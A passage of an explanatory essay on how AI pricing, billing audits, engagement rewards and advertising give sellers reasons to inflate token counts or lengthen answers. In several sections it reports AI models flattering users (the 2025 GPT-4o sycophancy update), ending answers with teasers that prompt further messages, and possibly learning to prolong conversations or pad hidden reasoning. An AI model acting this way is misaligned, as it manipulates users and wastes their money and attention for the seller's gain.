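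A dishonest seller doesn't need to find the longest tokenization, though. The researchers wrote a simple program that splits some of the tokens and reports the result only if it would pass. They tried it on answers to 600 prompts from Arena, with the models set to choose words more randomly than usual. For a small Meta model, the program overstated the count by up to 11.2 percent when $p$ was 0.99, 1.8 percent when it was 0.95, and 0.28 percent when it was 0.90. The extra revenue could more than cover the cost of running the checks.

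The larger figure depends on loose settings, which suit creative writing better than most other work. The test also assumes that the seller publishes its probabilities. If it doesn't, the customer sees only the text and the bill, and has little to check the count against.

### A price per character

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character instead. They prove that when a bill is the sum of its tokens' prices, the seller can gain by misreporting how the text was split into tokens unless the price depends only on the characters. To remove that incentive, the seller must earn the same from "Damascus" however it splits the word, even into eight single letters, so each token must cost as much as the letters in it. If every character has the same price, the customer can check the bill by counting characters.

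A seller converts its price per token to a price per character by multiplying it by the average number of tokens per character. With an invented average of 0.25, Terra's 5 dollars per million output tokens becomes 1.25 dollars per million characters. A million answers that consist only of the word "Damascus" would then cost 10 dollars, however many tokens the seller reported. At the per-token price, they would cost 10 dollars if the seller reported two tokens per answer and 20 dollars if it reported four.

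The seller's costs still depend on tokens, so its margin would vary from answer to answer. In the tests with the Meta model, 92 to 94 percent of answers remained profitable, depending on the margin the seller started with. The unprofitable ones had few characters per token, as answers in languages other than English often do. Sellers would therefore have a reason to build models that fit more text into each token. They might also be tempted to charge more for some scripts, which the theorem allows because it doesn't require every character to have the same price.

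A price per character removes the motive to lie about the count but, as Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge, not the motive to write more. If the model answers with an 80-character sentence about the city instead of its eight-letter name, revenue is ten times as high. Profit also rises, as long as each character sells for more than it costs. Amazon's standardized page count has the same limitation.

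Paying for quality would address padding more directly. Artola Velasco and colleagues mention earlier work on such contracts and suggest looking for a price that rewards both honest counting and good answers. Somebody would have to measure quality, though.

### Reasoning the customer can't see

Reasoning may account for most of the tokens on a bill, though sellers usually show customers only a summary of it. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), the company bills these tokens as output even though customers can't see them. The paper gives an example of a request that used 2,624 reasoning tokens. At Terra's price, that many tokens cost 1.3 cents, about five times as much as a 500-token answer.

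*CoIn* (2025) reports that reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one. At ten to one, a 500-token answer comes with 5,000 reasoning tokens. Doubling the answer raises the output charge by 9 percent, while doubling the reasoning raises it by 91 percent. A seller that wanted to sell more tokens would gain far more from longer reasoning than from longer answers, and its visible answers could get shorter at the same time.

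The seller could generate reasoning that doesn't improve the answer, or report tokens it never generated. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls both "token inflation" and argues for outside audits. A price per character would not help much, because the customer can't count characters in hidden text.

Auditing is difficult for a similar reason. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three recent auditing methods and found that a dishonest seller could get past all of them, because each relies on evidence the seller supplies. In the most permissive case, the seller could inflate hidden reasoning by an average of 1,469 percent, turning an honest $100 bill into one of about $1,569. Hoque and colleagues conclude that a reliable audit needs evidence the seller doesn't control, for example from a third party that reruns the same request.

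Even an accurate token count wouldn't show that the reasoning was necessary. A customer who pays for 5,000 genuine tokens may have needed only 1,000. Someone would have to judge how much reasoning the problem required, much as a taxing master would have had to judge how long a deed needed to be.

### Whether sellers lengthen answers for money

These studies show that sellers have a motive and an opportunity to overcharge, but they aren't direct evidence that any company has done so or has lengthened answers to raise revenue. Artola Velasco and colleagues ran open models themselves and calculated what a dishonest seller could have charged. Hoque and colleagues tested attacks on auditing methods and didn't examine real bills.

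Artola Velasco and colleagues expect the objection that a seller would not risk its reputation or break its own terms of service. They reply that strong incentives have led companies in other industries to do both, as when carmakers falsified emissions data, and that many small AI sellers have less reputation to lose. This is a fair argument for closing the loophole, though it rests on analogy.

Padding an answer is harder to detect than a false count because it breaks no contract, and no one has to order it. Preference training can lengthen answers without any commercial motive, so a company that earns more from long answers could just be slow to correct them. An outsider who saw only the long answers couldn't distinguish that slowness from an honest failure to fix a difficult problem.

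OpenAI's publications about its recent models mostly point the other way, toward shorter output. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, so that customers can do more within their usage limits. Southern's (2026) *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that Astra writes more concisely by default and that OpenAI suggests reconsidering instructions such as "be concise", which people added to restrain earlier models.

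Competition probably explains some of this. Developers can compare what it costs to finish a task, and a model that needs half as many tokens is cheaper at the same price per token. The comparison works best for tasks with a clear result, such as writing a program that passes its tests. Someone who wants an explanation of a medical letter can't easily tell whether another model would have explained it as well in half the words.

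Computing costs matter too, especially for users who don't pay by the token. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6's answers in ChatGPT more concise for people on its Free and Go plans and those who hadn't signed in, according to Releasebot. It did not change the main model for Plus and Pro subscribers. OpenAI may have wanted to save money on the users who bring in the least. But the same update reduced flattery, which costs little to generate, so OpenAI may have been trying to improve the answers instead.

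An earlier update is harder to attribute to cost. In May 2026 OpenAI changed GPT-5.5 Instant to give fewer overly long answers, both in ChatGPT and in the API, where developers pay per token. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to sell more tokens, it could have made the change only in ChatGPT.

Long answers also take longer to arrive. At a hypothetical speed of 100 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes five seconds and a 1,000-token answer takes ten, not counting any time spent on reasoning. For many uses, such as a voice assistant, the delay would be a bigger nuisance than the price.

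Sellers also let customers control length to some extent. OpenAI introduced a verbosity setting for developers with GPT-5 in 2025. Developers can also set how much reasoning a GPT-6 model does, from low for routine tasks to "max" for difficult ones (*OpenAI Publishes Model Guide for GPT-6 Family*, 2026). These settings help people who know how much they need, but someone who always chooses "max" to be safe may still pay for a lot of reasoning that doesn't improve the answer.

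### What OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models about length

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists the default behaviours in an early version, including "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits". This is sensible advice, but thoroughness and efficiency conflict whenever an extra paragraph might be useful, and the advice doesn't resolve that conflict.

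The 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec is organized around five values, starting with faithfulness to what people intend, and drops most of the detailed style guidance. The reason given in the list of changes is that style should depend more on users' preferences, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*. People who like long answers could then get them and others could get short ones, which no single length penalty can achieve.

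This makes the guidance more flexible but harder to test. An outsider can check whether a model keeps to a 200-word limit more easily than whether it wrote as much as a particular person wanted. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. The Spec is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI wants its models to do, but weaker evidence of how they behave.

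### Chatbots trained to keep people talking

A company can also reward a chatbot for holding people's attention, as YouTube rewarded videos for watch time. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes an early experiment by Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with AI characters. The company trained a reward model on labels derived automatically from what users did. The chatbot then wrote several replies to each message, and the app sent the one that scored highest.

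Chai tested this on groups of 10,000 new users. Conversations grew by up to 70 percent, and the share of users who came back rose by more than 30 percent. The company measured conversation length by the number of messages, so individual replies did not necessarily get longer. Users who return presumably get some benefit from the app, but Chai used conversation length as a proxy for engagement and did not show that talking more left people better off.

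In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

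A thumbs-up records approval, not time spent, so this wasn't training on engagement in the narrow sense. OpenAI also made several changes at once and didn't isolate the effect of the ratings. But the episode shows that a reward can go wrong even when it seems close to what users want. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the 2026 Model Spec's warning against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval".

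Some users have complained about answers that end with a teaser, such as an offer to reveal the one mistake that most people make. A teaser adds only a sentence, but it can prompt the user to send another message. It can also make the answer worse if the model leaves out something useful, as freelancers with a click bonus did in Serra-Garcia's experiment. It isn't clear from the complaints why models write these endings. Raters may like answers that offer further help, and preference training would then make such endings more common even if nobody rewarded longer conversations.

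### Ads between the answers

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August the ads were generating revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, and in October OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. But MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that some agencies had recently complained of poor results.

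ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August, so the ads earned less than a dollar per user per year. At Terra's prices, a dollar pays for about 286 of the shorter exchanges in the table, or five to six a week. The comparison is rough, because many users saw no ads and OpenAI's own costs are presumably below its list prices. Still, at that level of income, a company has little reason to use more tokens on each answer unless the extra tokens bring in more advertising.

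Whether long answers create more room for ads depends on where the ads appear. In October 2026 OpenAI began testing ads that appear while ChatGPT is processing a request, according to Schoon's *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026). Illustrations in OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) show them while the chatbot generates an image. With this format, a user who sends ten short requests creates more chances to show ads than one who sends a single request and reads a long answer. OpenAI can also sell ads during a delay, which weakens one of the usual reasons to answer quickly.

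OpenAI uses separate systems to select ads and write replies, so a fault in the ad system doesn't hold up an answer (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*, 2026). This separation doesn't by itself determine what OpenAI rewards in training. If the company rewarded longer conversations, the model could learn to prolong them without ever being shown an ad.
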